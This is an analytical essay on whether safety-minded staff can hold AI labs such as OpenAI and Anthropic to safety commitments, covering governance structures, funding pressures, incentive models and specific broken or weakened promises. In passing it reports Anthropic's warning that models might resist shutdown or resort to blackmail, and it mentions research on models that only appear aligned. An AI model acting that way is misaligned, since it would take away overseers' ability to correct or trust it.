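# Whether safety-motivated researchers can keep their commitments inside commercial AI labs

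## The labs, the people who join them and the question in dispute

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Many people at these companies, including some founders, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned its own technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. People who share that fear disagree sharply over whether it makes sense to work at a frontier lab. Can someone who joins one to make AI safer keep to that purpose once it costs the lab money, and does it change anything if they do?

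Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and two months later a new funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, without setting a date, and Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November.

Some safety staff at these companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, before the company decides on a release. Others work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, or look for signs that a model only appears to pursue them. Still others build safeguards against harmful requests, or keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Staff move between labs. Jan Leike, for example,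 co-led a team at OpenAI on the control of very advanced systems and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

Pay and interesting problems draw people to these jobs, as they would anywhere. The safety argument for joining starts from the belief that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one cautious person helps to build it. Research that might make it safe needs access to the newest models, which few organisations can afford to train, and company employees decide what to test and when to release. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its governance, applies the same reasoning to a whole company, arguing that good safety research depends on frontier models, that commercial success helps pay for them, and that only a viable company can start a "race to the top".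 Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay written while senior people were leaving OpenAI in 2024, adds that making ChatGPT somewhat safer does more good than building a perfectly safe system that nobody uses.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic began

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to pay for larger models. Investors in the subsidiary could earn up to 100 times their stake, and any profit beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. That episode prompted the company's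 effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 kept the nonprofit in charge but removed the cap on profits.

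Dario Amodei, then a vice president of research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety, and in early 2021 they founded Anthropic as a competitor. The other founders were his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Several of the seven had built GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and all seven are still at Anthropic. In its early days the company said repeatedly that it did not want to feed an arms race, but by 2024, according to Interconnects, many people thought it had the strongest publicly available model.

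### Structures meant to protect a mission

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive. The main ways of holding directors accountable therefore all push them toward the stockholders' financial interests, as Anthropic said when explaining why it wanted a different structure.

A public benefit corporation is a company with a public purpose written into its founding certificate. Its directors weigh stockholders' returns against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic both have this form. It protects the public less than the name suggests, because it legally allows directors to forgo profit but does not make them answer to the public if they choose not to. Each company has added a further safeguard.

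At OpenAI that layer is nonprofit control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the operating company and replace them at any time, though it is not the largest owner. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

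Delaware's attorney general set conditions for allowing OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). On safety and security issues, directors of the operating company may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the release would be allowed under the company's own risk thresholds.

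This is a strong power on paper, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. At first the only exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff for overseeing the company, and noted that OpenAI had never said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". The group also reported, in the committee's favour, that Kolter had testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no pushback.

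The agreement with Delaware called for a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board and to the safety committee. At the operating company, he is only a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and in 2023 he became one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's counterpart to these arrangements.

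The Trust's five members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust owns a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. That power grew in stages. Anthropic said that Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates his appointment to 14 April 2026. The trustees do not manage the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to act through the directors they choose. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

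Anthropic's flotation added another centre of power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Public investors cannot outvote it, however many ordinary shares they buy, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the share, so Dario Amodei does not control it alone. If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

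Employees also hold Class E shares, which let them vote on certain special matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing documents, the commentator thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This fits the 2023 design, which already let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. thezvi also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Outside stockholders therefore have little formal say at Anthropic, while the founders have a great deal. This makes the founders' motives, and to a lesser degree those of the staff, matter more than they would at a company with ordinary shares.

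### Promises and pay

A safety commitment is a lab's promise, public or internal, to do or not do something for the sake of safety. The most developed kind is the if-then commitment. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay releasing or even developing the model if necessary. A safety framework is a published policy built from such promises. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind also has one.

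Suppose the capability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The lab tests each new model, beginning with easy questions about chemistry and biology. As long as the models do badly, the promise requires little beyond running the tests. Once a model does well, the lab needs harder tests. The hardest practical test, which Karnofsky calls a limit eval, might have the model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If the amateur succeeds, the lab must either have safeguards that ordinary users cannot easily get around or hold the model back while its competitors sell theirs.

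A lab's promise is tested only when keeping it would require a sacrifice, possibly years after the lab made it. When tested, labs have kept some promises and abandoned or rewritten others. The wording matters because the lab is usually the one interpreting it. Karnofsky complains that thresholds such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leave much room for interpretation.

Staff also have a financial stake in these decisions because labs pay them partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. An equity grant vests, meaning that employees gain ownership of it over time. Four years is common in American technology companies, often with nothing vesting until the first anniversary. On those terms, with monthly vesting after the first year, someone with a grant of 4,000 shares who resigns after eighteen months keeps 1,500 and gives up 2,500. Shares in a private company are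 hard to sell even after they vest. Once the company is listed on a stock market, its shares have a daily price and employees can sell them easily, usually after a restricted period.

A safety researcher with equity therefore loses money, at least on paper, if delaying a model lowers the company's value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, and employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged. Someone who plans to donate their shares has less reason to be greedy but still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

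### Two accounts and three questions

The commercial-incentive account, also called business realism, holds that revenue, investors and competition explain what founders and labs do, whatever they say or believe. An Interconnects essay argues that the next generation of models costs so much that a lab must either look like a normal company to investors or have a big technology firm's money behind it. For that reason, its safety practices drift toward those of big technology firms, even if its culture doesn't change. The essay predicted that labs other than OpenAI would be acquired. Anthropic has stayed independent and gone to the stock market, but it still needs many customers to fund its commitments to buy computing power, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion.

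On the staff-values account, people who join a lab for safety reasons can keep that aim and change the lab's decisions. They design the tests, help write the safety framework, and are often the first to know when a result looks bad. Holders of this view can accept that commercial pressure is strong, but they think it leaves some decisions open and that those decisions depend partly on who takes part in them.

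The two camps often misunderstand each other because they treat three questions as one: what drives the founders, how the company behaves, and whether individual employees keep their values. A founder who sincerely fears catastrophe may still release a model early because a rival is about to release one. Pressure from large customers or a regulator may lead a founder who cares only about money to keep every promise. A researcher can leave a lab with the same views they brought to it, having lost every argument while there. That would count against the idea that labs corrupt people, but it would not show that safety staff have influence.

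Each question also needs its own evidence. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even where this hurts stockholders in the near term. The warning is some evidence of what the founders want, though companies also write such passages to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is poor evidence of what Anthropic will do when the opportunity is large. To judge that, one has to look at decisions that required a lab to sacrifice something. To learn whether individuals' values last, one would need to know what people thought when they joined and what they think now. Public resignations reveal some of this, but the people who resign publicly are hardly typical.

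A researcher's own commitments are separate from the company's. When a lab promises to withhold a model under certain conditions, its leaders can later amend the promise. A researcher may resolve to resign if the lab breaks that promise. No board can amend that resolution, and nobody else may know about it. The researcher can keep it by leaving if the lab breaks its promise. A lab can also follow its policy exactly while a researcher, after a few years there, stops asking whether the policy was strict enough.

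## How commercial incentives could explain what founders do

The commercial-incentive explanation starts with the cost of training a frontier model, which is so high that a lab needs outside capital. Investors and the companies that supply computing power then gain leverage over the lab. Rivals take customers from any lab that waits, and a founder who refuses to race soon no longer runs a frontier lab. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be greedy or dishonest, but it does require every step to be true. The documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing contain figures for several of these steps.

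### From the training bill to the race

In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on the computing capacity that trains and runs its models, about three times as much as in 2024. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Few founders could cover such a gap from savings, and charities do not make donations of that size. thezvi notes that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026.

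A lab's suppliers gain influence over it, as its shareholders do, and they are often the same companies. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A backer that suspects a lab might shelve its best model can instead put its money and chips into a less hesitant lab, perhaps one of its own.

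The usual example is Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits and had the legal power to replace their chief executive, but Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity pressed them to reverse the decision. Within five days Altman was back and two of the directors who had dismissed him had resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. However, the board had said that it lost confidence in Altman, not that a model was too dangerous to release, so the case shows who could overrule the board but not much about how they would have reacted to a safety decision. Commercial pressure may yet reshape OpenAI again. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure stood in the way of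 a good listing price.

Long contracts give suppliers more power over Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports roughly $500 billion in computing deals that Anthropic cannot cancel, including $110 billion to Amazon, $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to SpaceX.AI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX and so competes with Anthropic as well as supplying it. The SpaceX.AI deal costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can stop spending whenever they like. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

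If Anthropic held back its best model for three months because a safety test went badly, it would still owe SpaceX.AI about $9.3 billion for the quarter. Its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so this one bill would take more than half of a similar quarter's revenue, while some customers moved to a rival. That would put the company under heavy pressure, but a founder who said it could not survive the delay would be wrong, because at the end of June the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay the bill fourteen times over.

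The delay would threaten the lab's position. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards, and thezvi attributes this partly to a strong model from OpenAI and users' dislike of several new Claude models. So a weaker product can slow a lab's growth within a quarter. The damage would be greater if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, because a lab that started late would fall further behind every month.

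The last step in the argument is that competition determines which founders remain at the frontier. If two of five labs paused whenever their tests looked bad, and backers and customers moved to the other three, then within a few years every lab at the frontier would have a founder who raced, even though no founder had changed their mind. The cautious founders would be running smaller companies or doing something else. This argument that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier applies especially to founders who think good safety research requires frontier models, because their own reasoning commits them to keeping up, which requires giving backers what they want.

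A lab has to earn and raise enough money to stay competitive, but that is less than the most it could get, so "maximiser" is too strong a word. Anthropic's cash reserve suggests that the gap between what a lab needs and what it could get can be large.

### Why a company might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe

Commercial pressure explains why a lab would hurry, but it is less obvious why anyone would hurry towards something that might kill everyone, including the shareholders. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a November 2025 essay, explores this using a hypothetical company with exactly two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and a 90% chance that nothing happens. With Option B, the company is certain to lose 20% of its market share. Everybody knows these figures, and Option A has no hidden benefit.

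In this example, the company's value is proportional to its market share and is currently 1. If the world ends, it falls to 0.

- Option A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Option B: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

A company that follows its financial interests picks A, because the end of the world is financially no worse for it than bankruptcy. Its shares are worth nothing either way. thezvi makes the same observation about Anthropic's securities, noting that its stock and bonds would both be worthless if AI killed everyone.

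If the chance of destruction is *p*, Option A is worth 1 − *p*, and the company prefers it until *p* reaches 20%. More generally, such a company will accept any risk of extinction smaller than the share of its value it would lose by being cautious. Fiercer competition increases that loss, and so increases the risk the company will accept. A lab that would lose 5% of its value by waiting should tolerate a risk of up to 5%, and a lab that would lose half should tolerate a risk of up to 50%.

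Counting everyone's losses raises the expected cost of Option A to *p*(*V* + *W*), where *V* is the company's value and *W* is the rest of the world's loss. Caution still costs 0.2*V*, so A is the better choice only if *p* is below 0.2 × *V*/(*V* + *W*). If the rest of the world stands to lose 99 times what the company is worth, the break-even risk falls from 20% to 0.2%. Even that ratio greatly understates the world's loss. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, with a crude value of $1 million on each of 8 billion lives, the break-even risk is about 0.004%, or one in 27,000. Nearly all of the harm in Option A falls on people outside the company, whose losses don't appear in its accounts.

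The essay describes the case as over-simplified and presents its wider argument as proof that such a company could exist. It leaves open the net effect of the pressures inside real labs.

The sums also don't fully explain what founders do, because they show what benefits a company rather than the person making the decision. A founder who takes Option A runs a 10% risk of dying, along with everyone they love. Option B leaves a billionaire with four-fifths of their fortune. A purely selfish founder who was thinking clearly would take B. Greed alone therefore doesn't explain choosing A, and the commercial-incentive account must also explain why people would act in the company's financial interest when it conflicts with their own interests.

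The essay suggests several possible explanations that concern staff, such as hiring people who sincerely think the risk is small, replacing those who object, and keeping teams from pooling what they know. The law might explain what founders do. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, he says, Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders. But OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so the law permits them to choose Option B. The essay leaves open whether duty to shareholders drives companies much or mainly serves as an excuse for not making trouble.

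Founders' beliefs about the risk are a more likely explanation. Estimates of the risk vary widely, and people with low estimates are the most likely to start a lab and keep running it. A founder who puts the risk at one in a million can choose Option A without misgivings. This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's founders well, because they have talked publicly about catastrophe for years. An explanation of their choices has to show either how sincere worry can give way under pressure or why worried people would race.

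### Safety for as long as it is cheap

Some critics of the labs hold a stronger version of the commercial-incentive account, which they treat as a rule for predicting what labs will do. They grant that safety work influences a lab until it seriously conflicts with the lab's power or its progress towards stronger models. At that point, they say, the lab always bends or discards it. "Safety work" here includes alignment teams, internal policies, positions on regulation, and the founders' picture of themselves as responsible people.

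Whether research is cheap depends on the size of the lab. A research team might use more computing power than any university can afford and still take up a tiny part of the company's budget. The rule therefore allows for a lot of sincere research that looks expensive, and people who accept it think outsiders learn little about a lab from such research. They would look instead at what the lab does when its safety policy ought to stop a release worth billions.

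Founders can weaken their safety commitments under commercial pressure without being consciously cynical. Suppose a lab has promised to have a certain safeguard in place before it releases a model above some level of ability. The model is ready, the safeguard is not, and a rival will launch next week. At a meeting, one person says the policy was written before anyone understood the problem, another says that falling behind would give the lead to a less careful company, and a third proposes a revised policy that describes more honestly what the lab can do. All three may be right. The release goes ahead, and the people at the meeting believe they have acted responsibly. Anyone who cannot accept the decision resigns or stops getting invited. After several years of such meetings, the policies have only loosened. An observer who assumed from the start that safety work was meant to placate staff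 and the public would have predicted this result, although nobody at the lab ever thought of it that way.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* contains a milder form of the idea. Companies that survive competition will tend to have habits that help their profits, whether or not anybody designed them.

One objection to the strong version of the rule is that it fits almost any large organisation. It sounds about as plausible when applied to oil companies, universities or government ministries, and to any public-spirited aim other than safety. The rule could still be true, but it is not specific to AI labs. People with good aims inside other powerful organisations face much the same problem, and some of them get things done.

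The strong version of the rule is also hard to refute. If a lab gives up some money for safety, a defender of the rule can reply that the sum was small or that the publicity was worth more. If the lab gives up a great deal, the defender can call it a bid for power, as some did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Setting a threshold beforehand would solve this. For instance, the rule could be said to fail if a lab sacrifices 5% of a year's revenue for safety, sticks to the decision for a year and gets no evident commercial return. For Anthropic, which took in $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, that would be $1.75 billion. Somebody who believes the strong version should be willing to bet that this will never happen. One clear case would refute the strong version but not the ordinary commercial-incentive account, which implies only that such cases will be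 rare.

A subtler weakness is that "power" takes several forms, and a lab can often gain it in ways that nobody knows how to rank, such as courting governments or keeping its distance from them. When it is unclear which option is better commercially, the founders' values can decide the matter without any measurable loss to the lab. Labs under equal pressure may therefore behave quite differently.

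### The belief that someone worse would build it

The rival explanation is that founders race because they are worried. They believe that powerful AI is coming regardless, that a less careful company would lead if they stopped, and that the world is therefore safer with them in front. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic made a version of this argument to investors, saying that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. An OpenAI employee, commenting on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, reports that employees there also defend their work by saying that someone else would do it otherwise.

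Evidence about founders' characters modestly supports this explanation. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* describes AI founders as often researchers at heart, "more conceptual than capitalist". It also notes that many now sell some of their shares early and leave, sometimes for a rival, which would be unexpected of people committed to a mission. All seven of Anthropic's founders, however, have stayed.

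Suppose the figures in the toy case stay the same, but the company believes that if it chooses Option B, a less careful rival will go ahead instead and create a 12% chance of destroying the world. A founder who counts everybody's losses now compares a 10% risk with a 12% risk and picks A, because two percentage points of extinction risk outweigh any amount of market share. A company that counts only its own value also picks A, by a wider margin than before, since B is now worth 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.70, against 0.9 for A. Because both make the same choice, an observer can't tell which motive a lab has from the fact that it is racing.

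The argument then depends on how dangerous the rival would be. The founder has to guess, and has strong reasons to guess high. That danger can also change, because a lab that races gives its rivals a reason to hurry and cut corners too. People at several labs believe their own company would use its power better than whichever company took its place, and they cannot all be right. Another commenter on the essay finds it worrying that so many people at so many AI companies believe this.

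Commercial incentives and the fear that someone worse will build AI first would both lead a founder to race, so the useful evidence is behavior that only one of them rules out. If revenue, investors and competition explain a founder's choices, the lab should not give up large sums for safety and get nothing back, or campaign for a binding law that would cost it more than its competitors. A founder driven by fear of someone worse might do either. But that founder should not reject a pause that every serious rival had accepted and outsiders could verify, because nobody worse would then be about to build AI. Nor should they lobby against rules that bind all labs equally. If they had a comfortable lead, they should give up some of it to be more careful.

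Events in 2026 came close to testing whether commercial incentives explain what founders do. In September Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company joined in. Anthropic's prospectus, as thezvi reads it, commits the company to accepting embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access like an employee's, but treats the rest of the slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. A founder who feared a worse rival would take that position, but so would a company that expected no agreement and saw no harm in endorsing one. At the time of the call, Anthropic was planning to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, which also fits both explanations. Only a specific, binding deal that was open for signature would show which explanation is right.

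Both explanations can be true of the same person. Among people equally frightened of AI in the 2010s, those who found the "someone worse" argument convincing were the most likely to start labs, while those who did not became critics or went into other work. We should therefore expect founders to be sincere, and their sincerity is not evidence that the argument is sound. The belief that someone worse would otherwise build AI is also the easiest one for a founder under commercial pressure to keep.

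### Where profit and caution agree

Caution can be good business as well as an expense. Amodei has argued that companies want models they can understand and control, so commercial success follows from safety work, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). An investment analyst told the Los Angeles Times that models' misbehavior affects whether the labs can scale at all. A bank, for example, will not give an AI system access to its accounts if the system ignores instructions.

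Hiring also gives labs a reason to behave responsibly, because good researchers can choose between several rich employers and some of them care how a lab behaves. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic lists among its core advantages a culture in which capability and safety reinforce each other. Courts and regulators also put pressure on labs. After Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, began producing sexualised images of real people, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the company restricted image generation.

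These forces work best on harms that are visible, frequent and small compared with the company. xAI tightened its safeguards after the damage was done, which would be impossible after an extinction. Liability is also limited by what the company is worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion causes $15 trillion of harm, its owners can lose at most a tenth of that. Insurers might demand precautions in return for cover, but Anthropic has warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

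Customers do not always prefer the careful product, either. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, wonders in the Boston 25 News report whether American labs will rethink their guardrails as they face Chinese open models that will answer almost anything. So the profit motive gives founders a good reason to make models reliable and prevent scandals. But their incentive to prevent the rare and enormous harms that drew safety-minded people to the labs is roughly the same as in the toy case.

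### What Anthropic's flotation changed

Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion in its November 2026 listing and roughly $26 billion more in a private placement, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. The investors who paid that much gained very little formal control over the company.

Before the listing, a supermajority of investors held a termination right that Fortune compared to a kill switch. The Los Angeles Times notes that people who buy the ordinary shares now cannot outvote the founders and should not expect dividends in the foreseeable future. Amazon and Google are major suppliers, but they receive shares without ordinary voting rights.

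The founders also have a say in the part of the board that is meant to be independent of them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three directors. Ordinary stockholders and the founders elect another three, with the founders in the majority. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. It adds that observers expect the founders to control the committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic has used an exemption for "controlled companies" to put Daniela Amodei on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White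 House official.

Investors can still sell their shares. A falling share price makes the next round of fundraising more expensive and reduces the value of employees' pay, so the founders cannot ignore it. It also reduces their own wealth, since each sold only 3,378,378 shares in the flotation, about 1.4% of a holding of some 240 million, based on figures in Financial Express. They have to consider lenders too, because Anthropic's bonds are rated just below investment grade.

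This narrows the commercial-incentive account as it applies to Anthropic. If the founders keep racing, the remaining explanations are suppliers' bills, rivals, the share price and the founders' own beliefs, since public shareholders will not have outvoted them. Founder control does not guarantee good conduct, though. Google's founders also kept voting control when their company went public in 2004 with "Don't be evil" in its prospectus. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission charged Google with deceptively breaching consumers' privacy, and the company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

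More than 90 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing deal with risks. Many are routine, but the company also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings are weak evidence of motive. But Anthropic also states in the filing that it may put its purpose ahead of profit, which could make it harder for shareholders who bought after reading this to complain if the company later holds back a profitable model.

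thezvi reads the filing as an attempt to sound like a normal company, one that plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. In the risk section, the company acknowledges that models built this way could inherit flaws that are hard to detect, and could arrive too fast for it to evaluate them.

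## Cases where keeping a safety promise was expensive

Both accounts predict that a lab will keep a safety promise when it has to give up almost nothing to do so. Their predictions differ only when keeping the promise would require the lab to give up substantial money, time or power.

Bayes' rule shows how much a single case should change someone's mind. Their new odds on the staff-values account over the commercial-incentive account are their old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened under the first account divided by its probability under the second. The percentages here are illustrative.

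- If both accounts predict that a lab keeps a cheap promise 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and seeing the lab keep it teaches nothing.
- If the staff-values account predicts that a lab keeps an expensive promise 70% of the time and the commercial-incentive account predicts 20%, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Keeping it favours the staff-values account by 3.5 to 1.
- On the same figures, breaking the expensive promise gives 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, which favours the commercial-incentive account by about 2.7 to 1.

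If the lab keeps the expensive promise, someone who thought the staff-values account was 50% likely should raise that to about 78%, and someone who started at 20% should rise to about 47%. If the lab breaks the promise, the first person should drop from 50% to 27%. One kept promise and one broken promise nearly cancel out, so a handful of cases is unlikely to settle the dispute.

Keeping an expensive promise is weaker evidence when safety also brings in business, as it sometimes does. If keeping the promise impressed customers enough that a purely commercial lab would keep it half the time, the ratio would fall to 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. It can also be unclear who was responsible for keeping a promise. If a founder kept it out of conviction, that is evidence against the commercial-incentive account, but the safety staff may have had nothing to do with the decision.

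### OpenAI's promise of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips called GPUs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. The announcement was also a job advertisement, so the promise was immediately useful to OpenAI, but keeping it would later mean giving the team chips that others in the company wanted.

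The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it bought later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the work 20 units over four years. On an even schedule that was 5 units a year, which would be a shrinking share of the company's capacity as it grew. But OpenAI never fixed a schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said it was never told whether to expect 5% every year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

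About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received close to the promised share, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between quarterly budgets. Five of them said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, which left the team without its most influential advocate. Another source said the problem began in the team's first days.

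Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it. In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It later told a group of US senators that it had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, and that it was still keeping the commitment. The 2023 wording partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. However, it also wrote that the compute was for aligning superintelligence, which excludes most of the testing and filtering a lab does for products it already sells. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver most of the compute at the end,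 but that defence is harder to accept because the company disbanded the team that was going to use it.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people on a losing team have reasons to complain, but their accounts agree with Leike's, which he gave openly. OpenAI broke this promise in substance, whatever its exact wording still allows. Keeping it would also have taken fairly little compute. Spread evenly, the commitment came to a twentieth of the company's 2023 compute each year, for work that OpenAI had called critical to its mission.

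### Anthropic's reluctance to push the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and found an enormous market. The decision turned out to be very expensive for Anthropic, although nobody there could have known how expensive at the time.

People disagree about whether Anthropic had promised to keep holding back. Mikhail Samin, a critic who published a long case against trusting the company in November 2025, collected accounts from people who thought it had. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talking to Dario Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which was also an early investor, had the same impression. The writer Gwern talked to Amodei in October 2022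 and understood the policy to be that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only its second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first.

The first two generations of Claude fitted that description. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said beat competitors' models on most of the common tests. Waiting for a competitor to release something equally good would have meant offering customers a weaker product while trying to raise billions of dollars.

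Anthropic did not announce a change of policy. Some employees have since said that the company never made an explicit commitment and only had a set of priorities at the time. Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners took for a promise, or he may have changed his mind and told too few people. He may also have chosen words that reassured an investor without binding the company. There is no published text that shows which of these happened, but several people formed much the same impression, so it is unlikely that just one listener misunderstood him.

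This makes the case a poor test of whether Anthropic keeps its word, but a better test of how the company behaves when restraint means giving up more revenue. Anthropic held back a model in 2022, when the market was small and uncertain, and stopped holding back once the market was large. We would expect that order of events if commercial incentives drove the decisions. We would also expect it if Anthropic was acting on the argument it has made since its early days, that safety research needs money and frontier models.

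### The Responsible Scaling Policy, clause by clause

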